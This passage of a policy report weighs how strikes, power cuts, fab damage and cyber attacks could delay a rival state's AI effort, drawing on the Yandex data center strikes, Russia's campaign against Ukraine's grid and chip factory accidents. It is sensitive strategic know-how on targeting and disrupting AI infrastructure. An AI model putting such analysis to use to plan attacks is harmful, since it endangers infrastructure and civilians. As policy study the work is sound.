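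On October 26 Yandex contradicted them. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports the company's claim that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to more secure locations. They were not yet back in operation. UA.News' *Yandex has hidden its supercomputers following drone attacks* carries a longer version of the statement, which describes them as "currently being deployed at new computing sites".

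Neither account comes from a neutral witness with access to the machines. The specialists based theirs on the fires and how the buildings were cooled. Yandex could inspect the hardware, but it had customers and investors to reassure, and its home country was at war. When Reuters covered the lost cloud data in November, it still cited the company for the claim that the supercomputers had survived, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (*Яндекс" загубила безвъзвратно 3% от облачните си данни след атаките*).

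Yandex's claim that the machines were unharmed is probably closer to the truth, though the evidence is weak. The company admitted other embarrassing losses, including data it could never recover, and it would have had little reason to move three machines full of ruined boards and begin installing them elsewhere. Its unchanged budget is weak evidence that the chips survived, because sanctions may prevent it from buying new Nvidia chips at any price. Yandex might also have called the machines "unharmed" even if they needed thorough cleaning. The best test is whether the machines return to service and Yandex trains new models on them.

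The company's account implies that it lost at least 15 days of work on the machine at Vladimir and 18 days on the two in Ryazan, plus the time it took to reinstall them. The specialists' account implies that it lost years, and supporters of deterrence by sabotage need a delay closer to that. Neither outcome would have changed the race at the frontier, because Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China, according to an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university cited by the Council on Foreign Relations.

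### Fire, smoke and water

The first explosion did only part of the damage in these attacks. At the first UAE site, the fire led to a power cut, and according to Amazon, water from fire suppression added to the damage at some locations. In Bahrain, a near miss disabled a zone. MiroHost's building burned, and Olshansky told Stokel-Walker that no fire-suppression system can cope with a direct hit from a bomb, missile or drone. In the Yandex case, the specialists feared smoke more than flames.

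These effects widen the damage but make it hard to predict. Chips that have only lost power can work again once somebody restores it or moves them, as may have happened with Yandex's supercomputers. Chips covered in soot may work after cleaning, which the T-invariant specialists thought could take up to half a year, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026). Water or heat can ruin chips outright. Amazon still could not recover data from one UAE zone after six months of effort, which suggests that much of the equipment there was beyond repair.

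The operators mostly reported on services and data, which are poor measures of how much compute they lost. A cloud service can fail across a country because a few vital databases were in a building that was hit, even when most of the processors survive. Conversely, MiroHost lost a whole data center and its customers hardly noticed. A frontier developer that lost its main training site might keep its public chatbot running, and so appear unharmed while its research had stalled.

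Iran and Ukraine were retaliating against countries they were fighting, and they chose targets that would disrupt daily life or embarrass the enemy. Neither was trying to stop anyone from developing AI. An attacker that only wanted to destroy training capacity would pick different sites, care less about outages, and need to know what had happened to the chips.

### Judging the damage from outside

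After the Ryazan strike, The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* reported a large fire at an industrial site that also housed a machine-tool plant with military customers. Open-source investigators had identified the data center from online evidence, but the morning after the strike it was unclear whether Ukraine had aimed at it, the plant or both. Yandex acknowledged an incident with its power supply and gave no cause. Public outage monitors showed no widespread failure of its main consumer services, although the company later said the site had shut down completely.

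The article also called the site Yandex's largest, but later reports gave it the smallest power capacity of the three. Published accounts disagreed on whether the company had five data centers or six. An attacker's intelligence service would presumably have better information, but anyone relying on public sources would have started from the wrong total and misjudged the share Ukraine had destroyed.

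A drop in internet traffic after the strikes misled some observers about what had stopped. Cybersecurity experts reported that Russian bot traffic had fallen to 49 percent of its usual level, and President Zelensky said there was less hatred and provocation on social media. Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, examined the networks involved. According to 24 Chasa, almost all the traffic that vanished from the network of Yandex's search engine came from programs that index web pages. Traffic from the cloud platform included a wider mix of automated activity, some of it hostile, but Cloudflare warned that a fall in traffic from one network does not prove that malicious operations have ended.

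Even a data center's owner may need a long time to learn what an attack destroyed. Amazon could inspect its equipment and still took six months to establish that it could not recover some of the data. This probably took longer than necessary, because the company coordinated with local authorities, put staff safety first and tried every other option before giving up. An attacker relying on satellite images and intercepted messages would have to decide much sooner whether to strike again.

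The defender can also mislead the attacker about the damage. A state that feared another strike could exaggerate its losses, while a company that wanted to keep its customers could play them down. Iranian state media called the Bahrain site "destroyed" after cruise missiles hit it, Tom's Hardware reports, but Amazon still spoke of supporting its customers there in the long term. According to TechRadar, Yandex has not disclosed how its lost data was distributed among its sites or how many customers lost data.

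Equipment that survives an attack may be moved. Yandex's machines operate as three independent units that can go to separate places, and within 18 days of the first strike the company said it had moved all of them. To destroy them, Ukraine would have had to find them again, and a cluster of a few thousand older chips can pass for an ordinary data center. A defender couldn't move a million-chip site in two weeks, but it could salvage the undamaged part and spread it among buildings the attacker didn't know about.

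## How exposed is the electricity supply of large AI sites?

An attacker could stop a data center by cutting off its electricity. But an attack on the power supply, whether by missile or malicious code, usually leaves the chips intact, so the delay is about as long as the outage. Russia's attacks on Ukraine's electricity system since 2022 are the best evidence of how long a determined attacker can make outages last.

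### Where the power comes from

Data centers normally draw electricity from the local grid. They also typically have industrial-scale backup generators and uninterruptible power supplies, according to the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US military academy at West Point. An uninterruptible power supply is usually a set of batteries that takes over the moment the grid fails and gives the generators time to start.

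Diesel backup is more practical for a 20-megawatt site than for a one-gigawatt site. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a site drawing a full gigawatt would need about six million liters a day, or some 200 tanker loads. Developers also have less reason to buy backup for training than for a bank's website, because a training run can be delayed. Besides providing backup, batteries at these sites smooth the swings in power demand that occur when thousands of chips start and pause their calculations in step. Analysts at S&P Global list this among the main uses of batteries at data centers.

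Until recently, according to SemiAnalysis, every major AI cluster except Elon Musk's relied on the grid. As sites approached a gigawatt, developers could build data centers faster than utilities could connect them, so many installed gas-fired generators on their own land. The industry calls this "behind-the-meter" power because it never passes through the utility's meter. In another article, SemiAnalysis reports that utilities often face no penalty for connecting a customer late, and that many developers plan sites of five gigawatts or more in Texas, where permits for on-site gas are easier to get.

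So far, much more on-site power has been planned for data centers than built. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that data centers worldwide had two gigawatts of on-site gas generation operating in March 2026, about 7.5 under construction and about 114 planned. The tracking firm Cleanview (2026) expected data centers with their own power to reach 2.8 to 3.2 gigawatts by the end of the year, about 15 percent of the total power capacity of the sites on Epoch AI's list. Another ten gigawatts could follow in 2027 if every project with a signed tenant kept to its schedule, but Cleanview doubts that they will. New Mexico, for example, blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply a 2.45-gigawatt plant for OpenAI and Oracle.

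Estimates for later years vary widely. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) cites a Global Energy Monitor count of 189 gigawatts of gas generation planned for American data center sites, about twice the figure six months earlier, and says it is nearly impossible to guess which proposals are real. Haubert's *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (2026) reports an estimate by the energy data firm Enverus that on-site generation will serve 22.5 gigawatts of new American data center demand between 2026 and 2030, or about 36 percent of the capacity added. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros's *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (2026) puts firm orders in the on-site supply chain at 75 gigawatts. The last two figures could both be right, since a site without a grid connection needs more generators than its load requires, and manufacturers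 may deliver some orders after 2030. If Enverus is right, nearly two-thirds of the new capacity will still depend on the grid.

### What a power cut does to a training run

During training, the weights sit in fast memory that loses its contents when the power fails. Developers therefore save copies of the run's state, called checkpoints, to storage drives, which keep their data without electricity. A checkpoint contains the weights, the running figures that the training algorithm uses to calculate its next adjustment, and the run's position in the training data. When the power returns, engineers restart the machines and resume training from the last checkpoint.

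If a training run needs 90 days of computing and saves its state every four hours, a power failure at a random moment loses two hours of work on average and four at most. A ten-day outage therefore delays the run by ten days and a few hours. If an attacker cut the power for two days in every week, the run would take about 18 weeks instead of 13, and nearly all of the extra time would come from the outages themselves rather than lost work.

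The developer may be able to shorten the delay by moving the run to another cluster. Storage and network equipment use little of a site's power, so a few backup generators could keep them on long enough to send the last checkpoint there. Some servers may fail to restart after a sudden power cut, which would slow the run a little unless the site had spares.

A year-long outage would waste a large part of the short useful life of a site's chips, while the largest sites elsewhere kept growing. It would therefore do much of the damage of a bombing, but the attacker would have to keep the power off for the whole year.

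Leaving the chips intact may even help a state that wants to coerce its rival. An attacker that had only cut the power could offer to stop once the rival accepted terms, such as the verification that supporters of MAIM want. The rival would then get back a working data center, which an attacker that had burned the chips could not offer.

### Ukraine's grid under attack

Russia had struck Ukraine's power grid 5,796 times by February 2026, according to a Green Deal Ukraina report cited in UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*. The following figures come from *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025) and *Energy System Resilience*, both published by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. They may not all measure capacity in the same way.

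| Date | Available capacity | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | about 38 GW | |
| After the first year of war | about 19 GW | Russia had occupied, damaged or destroyed half |
| After spring 2024 | 12 GW | Russia had concentrated its attacks on the power sector |
| Before winter 2024–25 | about 15 GW | Ukraine had restored 3 GW |
| October 2025 | 17.6 GW (expected) | Ukraine had made more repairs and added capacity |
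| Mid-January 2026 | about 11 GW | Russia had attacked again |

Ukraine's demand in January was about 18 gigawatts, and the system could meet only three-fifths of it. Parts of the country, including Kyiv, went without power for 17 hours a day or more. The grid did not collapse, however, and *Racing against the next winter* (2026), an analysis by the Polish state research institute OSW, reports that from mid-March some days had no restrictions on household electricity, partly because of milder weather.

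Repair times ranged from hours to years. According to OSW, drones carry too little explosive to destroy larger facilities, and crews can usually repair the damage within several to a dozen hours. Missiles did longer-lasting damage. Over the winter of 2025–26, Russia damaged or destroyed about nine gigawatts of capacity, more than half of what Ukraine had before the winter. Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026) said that crews had partly restored 3.5 gigawatts by early March and that the government planned to repair or rebuild four gigawatts before the next winter. Restoring one destroyed heat and power plant in Kyiv may take longer.

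Oleksii Sobolev, Ukraine's economy minister, said that Ukraine had rebuilt much of the lost capacity but Russia had destroyed it again (Volokita, 2026, *Russia has damaged 8.5 GW of power generation since October 2025*). In September 2025, 19 drones badly damaged a thermal power station that Ukraine had just rebuilt after it was destroyed the year before. It has taken Russia thousands of missiles and tens of thousands of drones a year to deny Ukraine only part of its electricity supply.

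Ukraine adapted by raising its capacity to import electricity from 1.7 to 2.45 gigawatts and adding about 900 megawatts of small generators (Kyrychenko 2026, *Ukraine restores a third of its power generation capacity*). Imports covered about a fifth of consumption during the winter months. The IEA found that Russia had damaged or destroyed more than half of the large, centralized generating capacity but only 7 percent of the small, scattered capacity. Small units are harder to find and quicker to replace. Part of the gap must also reflect Russia's choice of targets, because destroying a small generator rarely justifies using a missile.

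Ukraine's first large battery complex, which opened across six sites in September 2025, can store 400 megawatt-hours, enough to power 600,000 homes for two hours. A one-gigawatt AI site would use that much in 24 minutes, so batteries alone could not keep it running through a campaign like Russia's against Ukraine's power grid.

None of this has ended the shortages. The Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group expects demand to exceed supply in 8 percent of hours in the winter of 2026–27 if Russia does no further serious damage to generation, and in 68 percent if Russian attacks intensify, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW*. The energy company DTEK restored power to nearly eight million households in November, according to UA.News' *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this winter* (2026).

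Ukrainian households were without power for 1,951 hours in 2025, or 22 percent of the year. If an AI site had suffered the same interruptions, a 90-day training run would have taken about 116 days. With only seven hours of power a day, as in the worst-hit places in January 2026, it would have taken about ten months. Those are serious delays, but Russia was attacking a neighbor whose grid it knew in detail from Soviet times. The United States and China each have well over 1,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, more than 25 times what Ukraine had before the war. An attacker could not create a similar national shortage with a few raids, and would have to cut power to particular sites.

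### How long replacements take

Repairs depend on spare equipment, and the largest items are scarce. These include the transformers that raise or lower the voltage between power stations, the grid and big customers. Buyers waited about 50 weeks for a transformer in 2021 and an average of 120 weeks in 2024, according to *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Power Magazine reports that Wood Mackenzie put the wait in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect generators to the grid.

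Two estimates for 2026 are consistent with a wait of two to four years for the largest transformers. Analysts at PwC, cited in pv magazine (2026), say high-capacity units can take as long as four years. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* puts the wait at more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest, and forecasts that manufacturers will open a great deal of new factory capacity during the year.

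Large gas turbines take even longer. Jaffe (2026) reports that the American manufacturer GE Vernova has 116 gigawatts on order or reserved and is now scheduling deliveries for 2031. Siemens Energy has a backlog of 69 gigawatts, and Mitsubishi has a backlog of 35 gigawatts for its large models. According to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026), GE Vernova expected to reach 20 gigawatts of annual output in the third quarter of 2026 and aims for 30 by 2030. More than half of its 116 gigawatts are reservations, not firm orders, so some buyers may drop out.

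These waiting times apply to ordinary customers placing new orders. A government that treated an AI site as vital to the war could take a transformer or turbine from a utility's reserve, or from a data center still under construction. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders first. Ukraine partly restored 3.5 gigawatts in five months of winter, while under attack, using donated and stockpiled parts. A richer country repairing one or two sites should be able to work at least that fast. Repairs would probably take weeks or months if the country already had suitable equipment, and years if it did not.

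The queues matter more if an attacker destroys equipment at many sites at once. Enough spares for one site would not be enough for ten, and every unit the government diverted would delay another customer's order. The IEA recommends that countries standardize and stockpile critical equipment and agree on emergency priority with manufacturers in advance. AI companies that order whatever they can get soonest are likely to end up with a mix of equipment designs, which makes spares harder to share.

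### Priority, on-site generation and harm to civilians

A government can decide who gets electricity in a shortage. Even in its worst weeks, Ukraine's system could supply about 11 gigawatts, nearly twice the combined power capacity of the world's five largest AI sites, including cooling and overheads. A state that lost two-fifths of its generation could therefore still run its largest clusters if it was willing to cut off other users.

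Priority for electricity helps an AI site only if the electricity can reach it. Damage to the Ukrainian grid often left the east short while the west had enough, and DiXi Group's forecast does not include the local shortages that occur when strikes cut large cities off from available power. An AI site in an area cut off this way could lose power even while the country as a whole had a surplus.

On-site generation avoids that problem but needs a steady fuel supply. Ukraine's experience with gas is fairly encouraging for the defender. Strikes in October 2025 temporarily cut its gas production by 40 to 60 percent, but according to OSW, production over the whole year fell by only about 7 percent. But a pipeline or gas plant can be out of action for weeks, and a site without a grid connection would have to shut down for that time or switch to another fuel.

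The strongest restraint on attacking a grid is the harm to civilians. Several times last winter, outages lasting days left about 6,000 of Kyiv's roughly 11,000 apartment buildings without heat, affecting an estimated two million people. Temperatures in many homes fell as low as 12°C. Singh (2026) points out in *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity* that water supplies are also at risk. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Russia's former defense minister and three senior officers over strikes on Ukraine's electricity system.

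A state that blacked out a rival's cities to delay an AI project could expect retaliation against its own cities. A general attack on the grid would be a much more severe escalation than a strike on a data center, and close to the most severe step that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list. If the defender kept its AI sites running by cutting off households, the attack would harm civilians without delaying the project much.

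A site that generates all its own power doesn't depend on the grid, but an attacker has less reason to hold back from striking its generators, because nearby homes would keep their electricity. Sites with both a grid connection and their own plant are better protected, because an attacker would have to disable the plant and black out the surrounding region.

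## How fragile are chip factories, and how long do they take to rebuild?

Chip factories, or fabs, stop easily. Earthquakes, power cuts and impure chemicals have all halted them, but most of those affected were running normally again within days to a few months. Nobody has had to replace a destroyed leading-edge fab. Judging by how long new ones take to build, replacing one would take at least two or three years, and longer if many fabs needed the same scarce machines at once. Most fabs that make AI chips are in Taiwan, so an attacker trying to cut off a rival's supply would probably have to strike a third country that the attacker may also depend on.

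### How an AI chip is made

An AI processor starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimeters across. The fab builds the circuits in layers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with material, print a pattern on it with light and etch away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. A leading-edge wafer goes through many hundreds of steps and typically spends three months or more in the fab. Manufacturers label each generation of the process with a length in nanometers, though the number no longer matches the size of any part of the chip. A lower number means a newer process that fits more circuits into the same area.

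The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV printing machines, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). ASML's older deep-ultraviolet machines can also print fairly fine circuits, but only by going over the same layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips.

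A processor also needs memory that can supply data quickly enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked right beside the processor. Other fabs make the memory, and an advanced packaging plant then mounts the processors and memory stacks on a shared base with thousands of very short connections. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging is enough to delay the finished chip.

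### Who makes the parts, and where

TSMC makes more than 90 percent of leading-edge chips, and Samsung and Intel are the only other producers, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. The industry consultant Handel Jones estimates that TSMC produces 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month in Taiwan, according to a December 2026 New York Times report relayed by the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News. TSMC's Arizona fab processes about 30,000, or 10 to 12 percent of the company's supply.

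The Arizona fab uses a 4-nanometer process, about two generations behind the newest in Taiwan. It can make Nvidia's Blackwell chip, but Nvidia's newer Rubin needs a 3-nanometer process, so it is made in Taiwan. TSMC plans to open a second Arizona fab, for 3-nanometer chips, by the third quarter of 2027, and by then it expects to be making 1.6-nanometer chips in Taiwan. The gap is partly deliberate. According to United Daily News, Taiwan requires TSMC's overseas fabs to stay at least one generation behind, to give the United States and its allies a reason to defend the island. TSMC eventually wants to make at least 100,000 wafers a month in Arizona, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*, but it has set no date.

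Packaging is even more concentrated. TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia, so processors made in Arizona are flown to Taiwan for packaging before use. The company plans at least two packaging plants in Arizona. Nvidia alone holds about 60 percent of TSMC's capacity for the kind of packaging AI chips use, according to Hart (2026) in *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race*.

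Three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50 percent of the revenue, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent (shares are rounded), according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). SK hynix and Samsung are South Korean and Micron is American, so losing South Korea's memory fabs could delay AI chip production almost as badly as losing Taiwan's fabs.

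China has its own version of this chain, but each part is weaker. SMIC, the largest Chinese chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's AI chips. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC has to use the older kind. Hart puts SMIC's best stable process one to two generations behind TSMC's. That seems to understate the gap, since analysts usually class the process as 7-nanometer and TSMC already makes 2-nanometer chips. China's CXMT had 9 percent of the world market for DRAM, the ordinary memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM, in the third quarter of 2026. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) cites a forecast that this share could fall as South Korean companies begin to supply the newest HBM. China does have plenty of older equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that it bought a third of the machines ASML sold in 2025, by number, mostly for fabs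 that make less advanced chips.

### What accidents have done to fabs

An accident can stop a fab, spoil the wafers inside it or destroy the plant, and recovery time depends mainly on which of these happens. Recovering from a stoppage alone may take only days. In 2018, malware halted several TSMC fabs for about three days without damaging them.

If the wafers are ruined too, the fab has to start new ones, which leaves a gap in deliveries even after every machine is working. A fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month and takes three months to finish each one has about 90,000 in process. If it lost them all, it would deliver nothing for three months after restarting. In practice, many wafers survive because they are in sealed containers between steps.

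Damage to the plant is worse because the owner must clean or replace machines before production can resume. The table lists the best-known accidents of the past three decades. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

| Accident | Cause | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, September 1999 | A magnitude 7.6 earthquake cut power across most of the island | Hundreds of millions of dollars across the chip industry | Most fabs were close to normal within about two weeks |
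| Texas, February 2021 | Power cuts during a winter storm shut the fabs of Samsung, NXP and Infineon | At Samsung, about 71,000 wafers affected and 300 to 400 billion won lost ($270 to $360 million) | About six weeks at Samsung, about four months at Infineon |
| Renesas, Japan, March 2021 | An electrical fault in one machine started a fire | 23 machines | Production restarted after four weeks and reached full capacity after 14 |
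| Kioxia and Western Digital, Japan, early 2022 | Impure material entered two flash-memory plants | About 7 billion gigabytes of flash memory, by Western Digital's count | Several weeks |
| Taiwan, April 2024 | A magnitude 7.4 earthquake | About NT$3 billion ($92 million) at TSMC, mostly wafers in process | More than 70 percent of TSMC's machines ran again within ten hours, and all of them by the third day |

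Taiwan's fabs seem to have become sturdier between the 1999 and 2024 earthquakes. In 1999, the loss of power caused much of the harm. In 2024, after years of work on earthquake protection, TSMC kept its power and reported no structural damage or damage to its EUV machines. The comparison is imperfect because the 2024 earthquake struck off the east coast and most of the fabs are in the west.

Power cuts hurt a fab much more than a data center. A training run can resume from its last checkpoint as soon as the electricity returns, but Samsung's Texas fab needed about six weeks to recover from a days-long outage, even though the utility had given warning and staff had shut the machines down in an orderly way. A fab needs extremely pure air, water and gases. When the systems that supply them stop, engineers must clean and test the plant, then recalibrate the machines one by one.

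The Renesas fire is the closest of these cases to a deliberate attack. It burned about a twentieth of one cleanroom, the dust-free hall where a fab keeps its machines, but smoke spread further and the whole line stopped. Customers and suppliers sent engineers, and the Japanese government asked equipment makers to give Renesas priority, but full recovery still took more than three months. The fab made fairly old types of chip, mainly for cars, so it could find replacement machines much more easily than a leading-edge fab. None of the accidents in the table destroyed an EUV machine, let alone a whole building, so their recovery times are a lower bound for recovery after an attack.

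Earlier accidents also happened when the industry had some spare capacity. TSMC expected to make up most of the output it lost in April 2024 within the same quarter. By December 2026 it had much less capacity to make up lost output. According to Mint, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked to customers at a ceremony in Arizona that he had no more wafers to share.

### Helium and the Gulf war

An attacker might be able to disable fabs without striking them, by cutting off something they need. The 2026 war in the Gulf halted Qatar's output of helium, which chipmakers use to find leaks, carry other gases and cool wafers. During etching, fabs cool the wafer by blowing helium over its back. AP's *Iran war halts Qatar helium output, threatening global tech supply chains* (2026) quotes a South Korean specialist who says that current processes have no viable replacement for helium in this use.

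Qatar, which extracts helium from natural gas, produced about 30 percent of the world's supply until it stopped production on March 2 because of Iranian drone attacks. More strikes later that month did damage that Qatar's state gas company expected to take years to repair, and cut its annual helium exports by 14 percent. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz stopped shipments of the rest. Spot prices doubled within three weeks, though only about 2 percent of helium is normally sold on the spot market.

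Asia's chipmakers were badly exposed to supply disruptions in the Middle East. Taiwan got nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). According to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*, South Korea got about 65 percent of its helium from Qatar and buys 90 percent of its bromine, another chipmaking material, from Israel. The article also reports that South Korea's government began reviewing 14 materials and types of equipment that come largely from the Middle East.

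The war cut the supply of helium, but fabs kept running. Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026) reported that China had also banned exports for a time, but that by mid-July the United States had become the three countries' main source. At the end of the month, Wang's *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (2026) reported that their chipmakers had avoided broad disruptions. The shortage continued into November. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported that deliveries from one of a Minnesota chipmaker's three suppliers were restricted, but a chemist it interviewed had heard of no plant closures.

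Chipmakers had stockpiled helium and could find other suppliers. They could probably also outbid most other users, since helium is a small part of the cost of a chip. This is fairly good evidence that losing a third of the world's helium supply does not stop chip production within nine months, although companies have little reason to disclose small losses. A blockade of Taiwan would be a much harder test because it would cut off every input at once, including fuel.

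The repairs in Qatar also show how long complex industrial plants can take to restore. *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the damaged gas-liquefaction units should restart by mid-2029, which Qatar considers early even though it is more than three years after the strikes.

### Building a new fab

Fab construction times differ by country, but only by a few months on average. John VerWey, in a 2021 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for fabs built since 1990. The average was about 19 months in Japan, 20 in South Korea, 22 in Taiwan, 23 in China and 24 in the United States. Many of these fabs were smaller and simpler than a leading-edge fab is today.

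TSMC's recent projects have been slower. It announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, and *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) describes the plant as ramping up production after five years of construction. Later fabs on the same site should go faster. TSMC broke ground on the third in 2025 and plans to start moving machines into it in September 2027. It planned to start installing machines at the second in the last quarter of 2026 and to open it by the third quarter of 2027. Together, these schedules imply about three years from groundbreaking to the first chips, on a site that already had power, water, permits and an experienced builder.

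Peacetime schedules also depend on demand, so they don't show how fast a government could build in an emergency. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* lists a second TSMC fab in Japan as stalled after construction began in January 2025. TSMC's German fab, under construction since August 2024, will use processes of 12 to 28 nanometers, which are too old for leading AI chips. If war destroyed TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, the Japanese project might well restart, but converting the German fab to make leading AI chips would mean buying different machines.

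Machines may hold up reconstruction more than buildings would. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, up from 44 in 2024, according to its *Financial performance*. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that it sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026, for an average of about €240 million each. The company expects demand to exceed its planned supply in 2027 and 2028, and some customers want to order for 2029 and 2030. It had planned to raise capacity by 30 percent for 2028 and is now looking for ways to do more. ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, so it can't expand quickly by itself.

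If an attack destroyed fabs containing 100 EUV machines, ASML would need about 18 months to replace them at its late-2026 production rate, even if every other customer agreed to wait. If the fabs' owner received a third of ASML's output, replacement would take more than four years. Each fab also needs hundreds of other machines from a few American, Japanese and Dutch manufacturers. Governments could shorten the wait by taking machines from less important fabs or ones under construction, but this would reduce the supply of other chips.

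Money would be a smaller obstacle. TSMC's plan for Arizona now totals $265 billion for about a dozen facilities, after the company added $100 billion in July 2026, according to Chen's *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push*. That is six and a half times TSMC's worldwide capital spending in 2025 (TSMC, 2026). But a rich country could afford it, since the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to invest roughly $725 billion in 2026.

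Trained staff are harder to replace. In 2023 TSMC postponed the opening of its first Arizona fab by about a year because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. *Rebuilding the American edge* (Cheng, 2026) lists recovering long-lost technical expertise among the main difficulties of rebuilding American chipmaking. TSMC also prefers to introduce new processes near its development laboratories in Taiwan. A night strike that wrecked machines but spared most of the engineers would be much easier to recover from than a war that killed, trapped or scattered them.

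Recovery would probably take months if an attack damaged part of a fab but spared its most advanced machines, as the Renesas fire did. Replacing one destroyed fab would take about two to three years under strong government pressure. If Taiwan lost most of its leading-edge fabs, rebuilding would likely take five years or more because the builders would compete for the same machines and experts.

### Why the effect comes late

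If fabs are lost, installed chips keep running, and deliveries continue for several months because finished wafers are still passing through packaging plants, server factories and warehouses. A developer in the middle of a training run could finish it and start the next.

The shortage grows with time. If a state's compute would otherwise have doubled every year, it has 84 percent of the planned amount three months after deliveries stop, 71 percent after six months and half after a year. The stock also slowly shrinks as chips wear out and aren't replaced. So an attack on fabs can't stop a dangerous project that is weeks from success. It does the most damage years earlier, when the rival has yet to buy most of its compute, but at that point the attacker has the least evidence that the rival's AI is dangerous.

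The lag also gives the defender time to ration new chips, keep old ones in service longer and give AI priority at the remaining fabs. AI processors use a small share of the world's advanced wafers, and most of the rest go into phones, computers and ordinary servers.

### What the United States and China would lose

The United States would lose more compute than China if Taiwan's fabs were lost, because it buys far more of their output. American companies would lose about nine-tenths of TSMC's output and everything it makes with its newest processes. Samsung and Intel could replace only part of that supply, and moving a chip design to another manufacturer's process often takes a year or more.

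The Arizona fab could still matter a great deal. According to United Daily News, one wafer holds more than 60 Nvidia chips, and a Blackwell processor combines two of them. If the government used all 30,000 of the fab's monthly wafers for Blackwell and half of the output were defective, the fab would make about 450,000 processors a month, or 5.4 million a year. Each does more than twice the work of an H100, so a year's output would exceed ten million H100-equivalents, about half as much as all manufacturers had sold through 2025. This is a rough upper limit, since it ignores Apple, AMD and the fab's other customers. It also assumes that South Korea keeps supplying memory and that someone outside Taiwan can package the chips. Intel does advanced packaging in the United States, but scaling it up would take time, so packaging rather than wafers would probably be the immediate limit.

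China depends on Taiwan less directly. American export controls already stop TSMC from making leading-edge chips for China's largest technology companies, as Hart notes. But much of China's compute consists of Nvidia chips made by TSMC, including smuggled ones, and Chinese companies rent more of them abroad. All of these supplies would end. Chinese industry also buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan for its cars, phones and machines.

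China would still have SMIC, which is on its own territory, so its compute could keep growing while American growth stalled. China's growth would be slow, because Huawei produces only a few percent as much compute as Nvidia. The United States has so much more compute installed that its lead would last for years even if it received no new chips. If it managed to package the Arizona fab's output, its compute would probably keep growing faster than China's.

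The United States already restricts China's access to foreign chips, memory and machines by law, so it would need force only against SMIC and other Chinese manufacturers. China has no similar legal power over the manufacturers that supply America. To cut off most American chips, it would have to blockade or bomb Taiwan, which it claims as its own, and lose an important supplier in the process. A blockade would leave the fabs standing, so China could offer to lift it in return for concessions, but the fabs would probably begin running short of materials and power within months.

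## Could a cyber attack stop an AI effort?

A cyber attack could probably stop a frontier AI effort for days or weeks. No public evidence suggests that hackers could stop one for years, although sabotage that made a developer doubt its own models might delay it by months. Hacking still appeals to a state that fears the consequences of a missile strike. It can degrade a rival's compute and leave less evidence of who acted, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The effect would depend on whether the attacker steals information, secretly spoils a model's training or openly shuts something down.

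### Stealing secrets

Theft doesn't slow the victim, whose chips keep running and who still has the weights and code that were copied. It helps the thief catch up, because stolen weights give it a finished model without having to train one. A state considering force also learns what satellites can't show, such as which data center is running which project. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could spy on most AI companies through a single undiscovered flaw in a phone or an office chat program.

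Victims may learn of a theft late or never, because nothing stops working. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public. A developer that discovers a breach can usually lock the intruder out within days or weeks, but it can't take back what a rival has learned.

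### Spoiling a model in secret

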